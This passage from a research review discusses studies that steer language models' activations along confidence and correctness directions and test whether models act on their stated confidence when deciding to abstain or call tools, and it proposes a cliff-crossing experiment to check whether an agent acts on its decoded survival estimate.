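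These edits targeted the move itself, so they don't test whether the agent acts on its decoded location. To test that, one could change the activations until the probe decoded a different square, then check whether the agent moved as it should from there. The weak results don't prove that the agent ignores the information, since it may be stored in other layers or in a form that these edits don't affect.

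### Steering by confidence

Researchers have had more success with edits that change how confident a model is. An early example is *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024), in which the language model Mixtral-8x7B chose repeatedly between two buttons with random rewards. The model soon settled on one button, even when both had the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, barely changed this.

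The researchers estimated the entropy of the agent's choice at each step from 25 sampled responses. They then averaged the activations, giving more weight to steps with high entropy, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it wrote. The agent explored more and expressed more uncertainty in its written thoughts. In terms of the Tiger problem, the method targets the output distribution. An agent can be undecided between two buttons because it knows they give the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the vector represents uncertainty about rewards.

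Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked language models factual questions with four possible answers, then asked them again with the added option to abstain. The decision to abstain should depend on the chance of being right. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in its confidence when first asked lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The question's difficulty added little to confidence as a predictor of abstaining.

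The causal test compared the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it clearly preferred its answer to abstaining with those on 25 where the preference was narrow. Without any edit, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference between the two average activations to its activations on new questions lowered the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting the difference raised it to 66.5%.

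This is a large effect, but the vector may not represent confidence in the answer. The researchers selected the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so the vector may simply make that option more or less likely. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real answers. But the probability a model gives to abstaining is nearly the same as its tendency to abstain, so this analysis can't rule out that the vector directly changes that tendency. A vector built from the first round of questions, where abstaining wasn't an option, would allow a better test.

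In the same study, models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities of the answers did, but they helped to predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. In Gemma, information about correctness beyond these two measures did not help to predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). A probe chosen for how accurately it predicts success may therefore decode a signal other than the one that guides the agent's decision.

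### Directions for correctness

Several experiments have steered models by pushing their activations along a direction learned from right and wrong answers, usually without improving the answers. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing such a direction, and none consistently changed the success rate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one direction could make models start to refuse, but the correctness direction had no comparable effect. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) found that the corresponding direction in the language model LLaDA-8B changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer but not how often it was right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) could decode both correctness and confidence even at positions where steering had no effect.

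These failures are weak evidence about whether models use estimates of their own success, because a higher estimate doesn't supply a missing fact and so shouldn't make more answers right. If an agent uses such an estimate, changing the estimate should change how cautious the agent is, for instance how often it abstains or asks for help. The result for LLaDA-8B fits this pattern, to the extent that endorsing an answer shows a lack of caution. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *U-Space* that pushing models along directions built from words for doubt and certainty made them hesitate on simple questions. But a direction built from such words might make a model express doubt without changing its estimate of success.

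### Acting on stated confidence

If a model acts on its confidence, it should also require more confidence when mistakes carry larger penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. As with the risk threshold in the first section, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 95% for a penalty of 19 points.

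The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, and telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o did adjust when it abstained if they told it the minimum confidence for answering. A model may be able to apply a threshold but fail to work it out from the penalty, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

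Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted a sentence near the end of a model's reasoning that expressed either confidence or doubt in its answer. The model could then answer by itself or call a tool. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the rate of tool calls differed between the two conditions by a median of 20.6 percentage points. However, only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on random questions.

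The experimenters supplied the inserted sentence, so the experiment shows how models respond to a statement about confidence, not whether they have a reliable estimate of their own. It also suggests that an engineer could insert a probe's calibrated forecast into the reasoning to make the agent more cautious on tasks it is likely to fail. That could improve the agent's decisions even if it had no forecast of its own, but the agent would probably follow a wrong forecast too.

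### Testing expectations through choices

Another proposal is to extend the slip experiment to test whether the decoded uncertainty guides the agent's actions. Suppose that crossing the cliff pays 10 points, falling pays nothing, and the safe route pays an amount shown on the screen. An agent that maximises its average reward and expects to survive 34% of the time should cross only if the safe route pays less than 3.4 points. If the experimenter secretly lowers the slip rate to 10%, the agent should keep using that threshold, although the best threshold is now 7.3 points. The agent's choices therefore provide an estimate of its expected chance of survival that doesn't depend on the probe.

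The experimenter can then add the probe's vector to the activations until the decoded chance of survival is 73%. If the agent uses this quantity, its switching point should rise towards 7.3, and random vectors of the same size should have little effect. A vector that made the agent want to cross, without changing its expectation of survival, would also raise the switching point. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can offer more than 10 points for the safe route. Crossing would then be the worse choice even if survival were certain, so an agent that still crosses is responding to a push towards the action rather than to a changed expectation.
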